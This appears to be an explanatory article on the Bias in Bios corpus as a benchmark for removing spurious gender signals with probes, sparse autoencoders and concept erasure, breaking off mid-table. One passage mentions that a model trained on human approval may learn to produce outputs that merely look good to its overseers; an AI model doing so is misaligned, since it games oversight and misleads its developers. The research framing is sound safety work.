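# Bias in Bios as a standard test of removing spurious correlations

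## Spurious correlations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Bias in Bios is a corpus of about 400,000 short professional biographies from the web, which Maria De-Arteaga and others published in 2019. Each biography is labelled with the person's occupation and a binary gender. Since 2024, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have used the corpus to train a classifier to tell two occupations apart on data in which gender alone is enough to predict the occupation. They then try to remove gender from the classifier and check whether it still recognises the occupation. A good result is now common evidence that a method can find and remove an unwanted signal inside a model.

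### Spurious correlations

Suppose a program is trained to tell from a biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse, and in its training data every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The program could classify every training example correctly by using descriptions of the work (lectures and publications, or wards and patients) or by using "he" and "she". These two rules disagree only about female professors and male nurses.

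Researchers call the link between gender and profession in such data a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but the classifier is not meant to use it. Profession is the intended signal and gender the unintended signal. The problem extends well beyond gender. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of neural networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals and failed to learn the signs of the disease. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an AI agent that, during training, saw a certain formatting cue only with factual questions, which it typically answered by searching the web. When the experimenters attached the cue to a mathematics question that called for running code, the agent searched the web instead.

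Ye and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training objective. Standard training minimises the average error over all training examples, regardless of which signal produced the right answer. If the unintended signal is easier to learn, the model will rely on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) supports this with experiments in which models relied almost exclusively on the unintended signal when it was simple, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark.

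Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split their data into groups, one for every combination of label and unintended attribute, and reported accuracy on the worst group. One of their datasets has 4,795 training photographs of birds on swapped backgrounds, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test images, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. When they trained the network to minimise the error of the worst group and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%.

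Their remedy needs a group label for each training example and at least a few examples that break the pattern. The Bias in Bios test provides neither. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built it from two samples of the corpus. The classifier is trained only on the ambiguous set, which consists of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the training label perfectly. It is evaluated on the balanced set, which has equal numbers of male professors, female nurses, female professors and male nurses. The aligned groups, male professors and female nurses, match the training pattern, while the conflicting groups, female professors and male nurses, break it. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy at predicting profession among the four groups.

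To estimate the highest accuracy to expect, Marks and colleagues also trained an "oracle" classifier on balanced data with the true profession labels, so that gender did not help predict profession. Using Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, the oracle classified 93.0% of the balanced set correctly and 91.9% of the group it did worst on. A method that reaches about 93% in this setting therefore has little room to improve.

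Safety researchers care about spurious correlations because developers train language models on human approval. If the outputs that are good in the training data are also the ones that look good to the overseer, a model may learn to produce outputs that look good when its developers wanted good ones. Marks and colleagues give this as a reason to want methods that work even when no labelled example separates being good from looking good.

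### Linear probes

These experiments classify text with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 numbers.

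Marks and colleagues average the activation vectors of all the tokens in a biography, a step known as mean-pooling, which gives one vector $x$ for the whole text. They then fit a linear probe by logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each coordinate and a constant, and it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

A positive score means "nurse" and a negative one "professor".

A toy example shows the problem with training such a probe on the ambiguous set. Suppose that only two coordinates matter: $p$, which is $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for professors, and $g$, which is $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men. The probe's score is $\alpha p + \beta g$. On the ambiguous set $p$ and $g$ are always equal, so the score is $(\alpha + \beta)p$, and any two probes whose weights have the same sum give identical scores on every training example. On the conflicting groups $g = -p$, so the score is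 $(\alpha - \beta)p$. The probe classifies everyone in these groups correctly if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and everyone incorrectly if $\beta$ is larger. The training data therefore do not determine which weight is larger, which is what the balanced set measures.

Fairly incidental details determine whether a probe relies on gender or profession. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, found that their probes relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M and mainly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. Batch size, the number of examples the probe sees between updates, also mattered. With large batches on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's answers matched the person's gender less than 55% of the time, barely above chance. Smaller batches produced a more even mix of the two signals.

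### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

To remove gender from a probe, one first has to find it in the activations. Single coordinates, usually called neurons, are little help, because few of them correspond to anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to rewrite the same vector in better units. It is a separate small network, with two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, and the decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

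$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and each latent $j$ has its own column $d_j$ of the matrix $W_D$, which is a fixed direction in the space of activations. So the SAE writes the vector as a weighted sum of directions, plus whatever it failed to capture:

$$x = \sum_j h_j d_j + b_D + \varepsilon.$$

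The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error. Training in the basic design minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$. The first part penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents, so that most latents are zero on any given token. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways but keep the same general form. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the usual range.

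The SAE trains on activations from ordinary text, without labels for gender, profession or anything else. People work out afterwards what a latent might represent by looking at the passages on which it is most active. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a latent that activates on female-related words in biographies of women and another that activates on words such as "RN" and "nurse". They also asked people to rate the interpretability of randomly chosen latents and neurons from 0 to 100, and latents averaged 52.8 while neurons averaged 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so a less specialised group might well have scored them differently, and an average of 52.8 does not show that a typical latent has a clear meaning.

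Ablation means setting a latent to zero and observing what changes. In the usual procedure the reconstruction error goes back in afterwards, so that nothing moves except the chosen latent. The new vector is then $x' = x - h_j d_j$. If the SAE and the probe sit at the same layer, the effect on the probe is easy to work out: its score changes by

$$w \cdot x' - w \cdot x = -h_j \,(w \cdot d_j),$$

with $h_j$ averaged over the tokens of the biography. A latent matters to the probe, in other words, when it is active on the text and its direction lines up with the probe's weights. (For a neuron, Marks and colleagues substitute its average value instead of zero.)

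The same algebra shows that ablation can leave gender information behind. At the layer of Pythia-70M where Marks and colleagues placed their probe, the SAE accounted for 88% of the variance in the activations, with 61 latents active on average. The other 12% is in $\varepsilon$, and any gender information there remains after ablation. Gender may also be spread over many latents. If forty latents represent it and a researcher zeroes twenty, the other twenty still contribute to the probe's input. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero-ablation for *SAEBench* because it removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it. Two tests on Bias in Bios use zero-ablation: the SHIFT experiment, in which a person picks the latents to ablate, and SCR, an automated score derived from SHIFT.

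### What the two accuracies must add up to

A probe predicts one profession for each biography, and researchers score that prediction in two ways. Profession accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's profession. Gender accuracy is the share that match the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". On a balanced set, each figure limits the values the other can take.

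Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy on the aligned groups. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender, so $a$ serves for both. Let $c$ be the profession accuracy on the conflicting groups. For a female professor or a male nurse, an answer that is right about profession has to be wrong about gender, so gender accuracy on these groups is $1 - c$. Each pair of groups makes up half of the balanced set, and therefore

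$$\text{profession} = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + 1 - c}{2}, \qquad \text{profession} + \text{gender} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The sum does not depend on $c$. A probe that makes no mistakes on the aligned groups has $a = 1$, so its two accuracies average exactly 75%, regardless of how much it relies on profession versus gender. If it makes any mistakes on the aligned groups, the average is lower.

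On a balanced set of 1,000 biographies, 500 aligned and 500 conflicting, a hypothetical probe gets 480 of the aligned ones ($a$ = 96%) and 150 of the conflicting ones ($c$ = 30%) right. Its profession accuracy is 630 out of 1,000, or 63%. Its gender accuracy is 83%, because its answers match gender on the 480 aligned biographies it gets right and the 350 conflicting ones it gets wrong. The two accuracies add up to 146%, which is $a$ plus 50%. If someone ablates a few latents and the probe then gets 460 aligned and 440 conflicting biographies right, profession accuracy rises to 90% and gender accuracy falls to 52% (460 plus 60 out of 1,000). The rise and the fall are not separate successes, since both come from the same 290 conflicting biographies that the probe now gets right. The 20 aligned biographies that it lost take two points off each figure.

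Karvonen and colleagues (2024) state the 75% limit as a rule about biased probes and explain it by a trade-off between the two signals. The identity is more general, since it holds for any two-way classifier on a balanced set. We can also use it to recover $a$ and $c$ from published results that report only the two accuracies, because $c$ equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points. The table does this for probes before any ablation, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

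| Source | Model | Occupations | Profession | Gender | Sum | Aligned ($a$) | Conflicting ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | professor, nurse | 61.9% | 87.4% | 149.3% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | professor, nurse | 67.7% | 81.9% | 149.6% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Pythia-70M | professor, nurse | 72% | 77% | 149% | 99% | 45% |
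| Karvonen and colleagues | Pythia-70M | architect, journalist | 63% | 86% | 149% | 99% | 27% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | professor, nurse | 86% | 64% | 150% | 100% | 72% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | architect, journalist | 80% | 69% | 149% | 99% | 61% |

All six probes are nearly perfect on the aligned groups, so all six sums come out close to 150%, and the probes differ in $c$. The two probes for professors and nurses on Gemma-2-2B use the same corpus, model and occupations, yet one relies on gender and the other on profession. This is partly because Marks and colleagues deliberately placed their Gemma probe at the layer where it generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. How much gender there is to remove therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the probe.

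Because $c$ is an average over the two conflicting groups, female professors and male nurses, it can hide a difference between them that worst-group accuracy shows. For the Pythia-70M probe of Marks and colleagues, worst-group accuracy is 24.4%, almost the same as $c$, so the probe does about equally badly on both groups. On Gemma-2-2B, worst-group accuracy is 18.2% and $c$ is 35.8%, so accuracy on the other conflicting group is about 53%.

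By the identity, a gender accuracy of 50% means only that $a$ and $c$ are equal. A probe that answers at random achieves this too, so profession accuracy must also be high, ideally as high as the oracle's. A gender accuracy of 50% also doesn't show that the activations no longer contain gender, since a new probe trained on gender labels might still find it.

If a method brings the conflicting groups up to the oracle's level without gender labels, it has removed one unwanted signal, gender, from one kind of text. Does that show that it can remove unwanted signals in general?

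## How the biographies were collected and labelled

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied automated recruiting, where software often has to work out a person's current occupation from free text. They wanted to know whether a classifier would do this equally well for men and women. They needed a large number of biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender, and they used a program to derive both labels from the wording of the biographies.

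### From web pages to labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched its English pages for lines that start with two capitalised words, usually a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation title, possibly with other words in between. The titles come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification of occupations. "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", an invented example from the paper, fits the pattern and gets the label "nurse".

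Bias in Bios first identified the 28 most frequent occupations in a small part of a web archive, from professor and physician to DJ and yoga teacher. It merged a few titles, so an economics professor counts as a professor. It then ran the search on sixteen snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. They are 18 to 194 tokens long, with a median of 72, so most are a short paragraph.

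The gender labels come from pronouns, since people usually write professional biographies in the third person. A text that refers to its subject as "she" is labelled "female". Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked, describes the label in its notes to the code as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". De-Arteaga and colleagues call it "(likely) self-identified" because they assume that the subjects, or people who know them, wrote the texts, though they admit that they cannot be sure. Some later papers omit this caveat. *Balancing out Bias* (2021), for example, describes its data as limited to attributes that users have self-identified, although this corpus is one of its two datasets. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) describe the label more accurately, saying that they used pronouns as a stand-in because they had no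 self-reported gender.

Before classification, the researchers removed the first sentence of each biography because it states the occupation. For Nancy Lee, the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the rest of the text, such as her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes. Her first name and pronouns stay in, so the text still contains the words the program used to assign the gender label, usually several times.

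Cutting a biography's first sentence does not always hide the occupation. *Hugging Face*, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a selection of the software engineers' biographies under the name *bias in bios verified software devs only*. One of them still includes the words "previously worked as a software engineer at Google", so it can be classified without any understanding of the work.

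### Men and women in each occupation

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, counted the men and women in every occupation, but they almost certainly swapped the headings of the two columns. Their table has 3,696 male dietitians and 289 female ones, and 85% of its surgeons are women, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues report that women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. The column headed "Female" also adds up to 53.9% of the corpus, which is the male share given on the dataset card of LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, the copy on Hugging Face that researchers now commonly download.

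The mistake seems to affect only the headings. When Prost and colleagues compare the wording of men's and women's biographies, the men's texts come out as more masculine on average, as one would expect. Their measure of bias is the absolute difference between the genders, so it would be the same with the names swapped. But anyone who takes the gender shares straight from the table will conclude that 91% of the nurses are men. With the headings corrected, some of the counts are:

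| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 53,438 | 65,049 | 45.1% |
| Nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 90.9% |
| Architect | 2,409 | 7,747 | 23.7% |
| Journalist | 9,896 | 10,110 | 49.5% |
| Surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 14.8% |
| Dietitian | 3,696 | 289 | 92.7% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,274 | 9.6% |
| All 28 occupations | 183,461 | 214,446 | 46.1% |

(The last row adds up to 397,907, which is 567 more than the total that Prost and colleagues give in their text. The reason is unclear.)

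Professors outnumber nurses in the corpus by about six to one, and nearly half of the professors are women. Among the two groups combined, a woman is therefore three times as likely to be a professor as a nurse, so gender alone would never justify the answer "nurse". The experimenters created the perfect correlation between gender and profession in the ambiguous set. That is reasonable for a controlled test, but the correlation is far stronger than the one on the web pages.

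The 1,738 male nurses also limit the size of the test. An experimenter who draws the balanced set from the quarter of the corpus reserved for testing has only about 430 male nurses, and so at most about 1,700 biographies across the four groups. With 430 people in a group, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by almost three points in either direction, so small differences in worst-group accuracy between two methods may be due to chance.

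Across the whole corpus, occupation helps predict gender. By these counts, always guessing the majority gender of a person's occupation would be right about 63% of the time, against 54% for always guessing "male". *TaCo* (2023), which proposes a method for removing gender from a model's representations, points out that if gender can no longer be predicted as accurately as occupation alone allows, occupation can't be predicted perfectly. This limit doesn't apply to the balanced set, where knowing the occupation doesn't help predict gender.

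### The copies in circulation

De-Arteaga and colleagues released their code but not the biographies. Recreating the corpus takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores, according to Microsoft's notes, and the result is slightly different each time.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, ended up with 393,423 biographies. They explained that the original had 399,000 and that 5,557 were no longer available on the web. LabHC repeats the figure of 5,557 on its card and presents its copy as the version of Ravfogel and colleagues. The numbers do not bear this out:

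| Version | Biographies | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 397,340 | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 393,423 | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 |
| LabHC | 396,189 | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 |

LabHC's copy has 396,189 biographies, 1,151 fewer than the 397,340 in the original paper but 2,766 more than the version from Ravfogel and colleagues that it supposedly reproduces. It looks much more like the corpus in *Balancing out Bias*, which came from rerunning the scripts of Ravfogel and colleagues and had about 396,000 biographies, 257,000 of them for training. The shortfall of 5,557 given for the Ravfogel version only makes sense if the original total was roughly 399,000. Compared with the published total, that version was missing 3,917.

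A difference of one per cent in size is unlikely to change any conclusion, but differences in how the data are split matter more. LabHC's validation set is slightly larger than the original one although the corpus as a whole is smaller, so someone must have divided the data again, and a biography that one group trains on may be in another group's test set. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses two different splits, one for each of two kinds of representation from BERT (an older Google language model), to match earlier work. Accuracies from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

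The corpus remains popular, and in October 2026 *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still listed it among three standard benchmarks for concept erasure. It has also been used in work on images. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the 257,478 biographies in LabHC's training split to control gender in generated pictures. LabHC provides one text per person, with names and pronouns included. Researchers who want them removed have to do it themselves, and their methods differ. *TaCo*, for instance, replaces first names with "Sam".

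### Deleting names and pronouns in 2019

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked how much of a classifier's unequal treatment of men and women came from explicit gender indicators, meaning first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They trained occupation classifiers on three representations of the text:

- A bag of words records which words occur in the biography and ignores their order. A logistic regression then predicts the occupation.
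- Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in a biography and again used logistic regression.
- A recurrent neural network reads the embeddings in order, in both directions, and learns how much weight to give each word.

*Bias in Bios* trained each classifier once on the full text and once on a "scrubbed" text, with the subject's first name and eleven words deleted: *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*.

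Bias in Bios measures bias as the gap in true positive rate, which is the women's rate minus the men's. The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would find fewer women surgeons than there are.

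Across the 28 occupations, the gap favoured women more where their share of the occupation was higher, and scrubbing weakened this relationship without removing it. The researchers also tested the classifiers on full texts with first names removed and all other gender indicators swapped. The last column shows how many predictions changed.

| Representation | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | Same, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by swapping |
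|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues give the classifiers' overall accuracy only in a chart and describe it as roughly the same with and without scrubbing. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the full-text experiment on their own copy and got 78.2% for the bag of words and 78.1% for word embeddings, which they summed instead of averaging. With a recurrent network, Prost and colleagues measured 81.8% on the full text and 80.4% after scrubbing a somewhat longer list of words, while the average gap fell from 9.1 to 7.0 points. Deleting the most obvious gender words therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but most of the gap remains.

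To find out whether scrubbed texts still reveal gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict it. They used a sample with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help and guessing would be right half the time. The bag of words reached 65.5% and the recurrent network 68.2%. (The 21 is odd. By the corrected counts, only 17 occupations have 1,000 people of each gender even in the whole corpus, so either the number is a slip or some biographies entered the sample more than once.)

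Prost and colleagues report a similar fall in gender prediction accuracy after scrubbing, from 86% to 68%, but their result means something different. They trained their gender classifier on the internal representation of a network that had learnt to predict occupations, and they did not balance the data. Since occupation alone predicts gender correctly 63% of the time, other clues may account for only about five points of the 68%.

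The words that most helped the recurrent network predict gender from scrubbed texts were *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. An occupation classifier trained on scrubbed texts also gave the word *women* more weight, in every occupation, than one trained on full texts did. This suggests that the network used these words as substitutes for the missing pronouns, but the weights alone are weak evidence, because a word can have a large weight and still make little difference to the prediction. Baksi and colleagues offer better evidence because they changed the text. They took biographies without pronouns, found the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's representation, and deleted them. The bias of a pre-trained BERT classifier then fell in every occupation. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in the training data had made no difference.

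Some of the gender information left after scrubbing may be worth keeping. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may specialise in different things within an occupation. For example, if female physicians were more likely than male physicians to be paediatricians, the word "children" would predict gender but also be good evidence that someone is a physician. A method that removed every trace of gender would have to remove some of that evidence too.

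### How often the labels are wrong

The labels come from simple text patterns, so some of them must be wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how many on a sample large enough to be useful. In the one direct check, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) labelled 20 random biographies by hand for *MultiContrievers*, a study of models that search for documents, and agreed with the corpus on all of them. That is reassuring, but if 14% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still be free of errors about one time in twenty. Given the make-up of the corpus, such a sample would on average contain about six professors and one nurse.

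Other annotation projects did not measure how often the labels are wrong. For *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), paid annotators marked the words that explained the occupation in 100 biographies from *medical-bios*, a smaller release of 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations. The question already contained the label ("Why is the person in the following short bio described as a" nurse, for example), so the annotators weren't asked whether it was correct. An AI model checked the labels for the selection of software engineers on Hugging Face, but the selection contains only the biographies that passed, so it doesn't give an error rate either.

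The oracle probe of Marks and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how many profession labels are wrong at random. No classifier can predict random errors, so if a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reader would agree with only about 90% of them. The oracle agreed with 93.0% of the labels for professors and nurses, so random errors in that pair can't be much more common than 7%. They are probably rarer, since some of the disagreement must come from the probe's own mistakes. Labels for similar occupations, such as physician and surgeon, could well contain more errors.

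Systematic labelling errors are a bigger worry than random ones, and the way the program assigned occupations makes one likely. It takes a single occupation for each biography from one sentence, which is then removed. A professor of nursing is labelled "professor", and the remaining text may describe a nursing degree, years on a hospital ward and research on patient care. Since 91% of the nurses are women, most professors of nursing are presumably women too, which puts them among the female professors, one of the two conflicting groups. A probe that ignored gender would still call some of them nurses, and each of these answers would count as evidence that it relied on gender. Nobody has counted such cases, though it would not be hard.

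The software engineer label is similarly loose in the published biographies. The automatic check accepted one person who is also a composer, which is another of the 28 occupations, and a former programmer who runs a consultancy on diversity in technology firms.

Gender labels can be wrong when a biography mentions someone else, such as a husband or a colleague, because the program can mistake that person's pronoun for the subject's. People who use neither "he" nor "she" have no correct label. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the binary scheme erases them.

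Bias in Bios treats two biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation match and the middle names do not conflict. This rule discards one biography when two different physicians have the same name. It also keeps both biographies when one website introduces a person as a physician and another as a professor. The two texts may be nearly identical but have different labels, and one can end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

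Some biographies contain leftover text from the web page. Several of the software engineers' biographies end in "Read More" or "FULL PROFILE", and one ends with a date. Another starts with "Louis. His team", probably because the program took the full stop in "St. Louis" for the end of the first sentence. This is harmless for most purposes, although a probe could in principle use a latent that is active on "Read More" if the phrase were more common on one occupation's pages than on another's.

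Random label errors lower every method's accuracy by a similar amount, and they also affect any score computed from these accuracies, including SCR. They matter most when accuracy is high. A method at 92% or 93% may already be as accurate as the labels allow, even if it seems to have a few points left to gain.

The texts alone do not show which clues a given probe relies on. The list that starts with *women* and *husband* comes from one recurrent network of 2019, and a probe on Gemma-2-2B may use other words, or hardly any besides the pronouns. The texts also do not show what a method has removed. If profession accuracy rises to the oracle's level, the method may have removed gender in a broad sense, or little more than "he" and "she". The difference matters to anyone hoping to use the method on an unwanted signal that has no such words. One way to test this is to delete the gendered words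 before training and compare the results, as *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* does for the professors and nurses. Another is to train a fresh classifier on the edited activations and see whether it can still predict gender.

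## Removing gender with the help of gender labels

Bias in Bios became a test of debiasing about four years before anyone tried sparse autoencoders on it. A researcher can use its gender labels to remove gender from a model's representation of the text, and its occupation labels to check how much useful information was lost in the process. Concept erasure methods like this edit representations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them.

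Researchers judge erasure by three numbers. Occupation accuracy should stay high. The gap in true positive rate between women and men, which De-Arteaga and colleagues measured on the unedited texts, should shrink. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors should predict gender no better than always guessing "male", which is right about 54% of the time. Researchers usually combine the gaps for all 28 occupations by taking their root mean square, so that a gap in women's favour cannot cancel one in men's.

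### Iterative nullspace projection

The method in *Null It Out*, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), relies on a simple property of linear classifiers. A classifier with weights $w$ responds only to the part of a vector $x$ that lies along $w$. If we subtract that part from every vector,

$$x' = P_w x, \qquad P_w = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2},$$

then $w \cdot x'$ is zero for every biography and the classifier gives everyone the same answer. (The vectors for which $w \cdot x$ is zero form the nullspace of $w$.) One pass is rarely enough, because many directions predict gender to some extent, so the procedure repeats:

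1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto its nullspace.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and continue until no classifier beats guessing the majority.
4. Combine all the projections into one matrix $P$ and train the final occupation classifier on $Px$.

Each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 rounds for a bag of words, 150 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. In each round they trained the gender classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable in the vectors across the whole corpus and still be detectable among nurses alone.

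| Representation | Occupation accuracy, before and after | Gap in points, before and after | Correlation of gap with share of women, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With word embeddings and BERT, INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by five or six points. It also did much better than deleting names and pronouns, even though it kept those words in the text. Deleting them had left a correlation of 0.71 for word embeddings. In the bag of words, each weight belongs to one word, and the weights that changed most were those of *ms*, *mr*, *his* and *her*. Some of the other words whose weights changed a lot had no obvious link to gender, and Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that these reflect accidental correlations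 in the data.

On vectors for single words, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words perfectly before INLP and with 49.3% accuracy afterwards. INLP is designed only to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender, and a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one failed attempt to recover gender is weak evidence that it has been removed.

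### LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a single formula. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess about gender if, and only if, the women's and men's biographies have the same average vector. LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared change.

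Let $\mu$ be the average of all the vectors, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix (which records how much the vectors vary in each direction) and $\delta$ the women's average minus the men's. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta .$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards the women's side. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ raises the fraction by one, so the women's average loses one more $\delta$ than the men's, which makes the two averages equal. LEACE removes one dimension, whereas INLP removed up to 300 from BERT.

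Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, applied LEACE to all 28 occupations, using a BERT model fine-tuned on the biographies. Accuracy barely changed, from 81.3% to 81.1%, but the gap only fell from 14.2 to 12.1 points. When they retrained the model's last layer on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 13.1 points. The gap also grew after retraining in the original *LEACE* experiments on the corpus. The retrained layer probably uses gender information that remains within occupations.

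The guarantee is exact on the data used to fit the formula but only approximate on new biographies. It does not cover nonlinear classifiers or a linear classifier restricted to nurses' biographies. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a common check, training a linear probe for the erased attribute on the fitting data, must give chance accuracy, so it provides no evidence about new data.

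### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, but on this corpus they make occupation much harder to predict. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose a projection called LEOPARD, which tries to match the whole distributions of the women's and men's vectors, whereas LEACE matches only their averages. The "cascaded" form of LEOPARD applies LEACE first. They compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to scatter the vectors within each gender. All the figures are for BERT, with neural networks as the classifiers.

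| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Removing gender can reduce gender accuracy almost to chance, but occupation accuracy then falls by 14 points or more. Keeping more dimensions reduces this loss. With 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70.1% and the gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 15.6 to 10.6 points.

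Much of this loss is unavoidable because occupation itself predicts gender in the corpus. He and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with two classes. If the task and the attribute are correlated, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must reveal the attribute among examples of the same class. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* shows this effect in the biographies, where a neural network could still separate men from women within each profession after earlier nonlinear methods were applied. The paper's own method, Obliviator, edits the vectors in many small rounds, each of which reduces the statistical dependence on gender while trying to keep the dependence on occupation. It keeps more occupation information than the earlier methods for the same reduction in gender information, and the loss is smaller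 for representations from more capable language models.

All of these methods learn from gender labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, also uses the gender label during erasure and uses the occupation label only for evaluation. The results on the full corpus therefore show how well a method removes an attribute that people have already labelled, in data where every occupation includes both men and women. They do not test whether a method can discover an unwanted signal.

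### Why erasure fails on the ambiguous set

On the ambiguous set, gender labels are no help. In the earlier toy example, with profession $p$ and gender $g$ as the two axes, the training data contain female nurses at $(1, 1)$ and male professors at $(-1, -1)$. The women's average minus the men's is $(2, 2)$, which points along the diagonal. The nurses' average minus the professors' is also $(2, 2)$, because the two sets of labels are identical apart from their names. Nothing in the data distinguishes a gender direction from a profession direction, so an eraser that removes "gender" has to remove the diagonal:

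| Group | Position ($p$, $g$) | After removing the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
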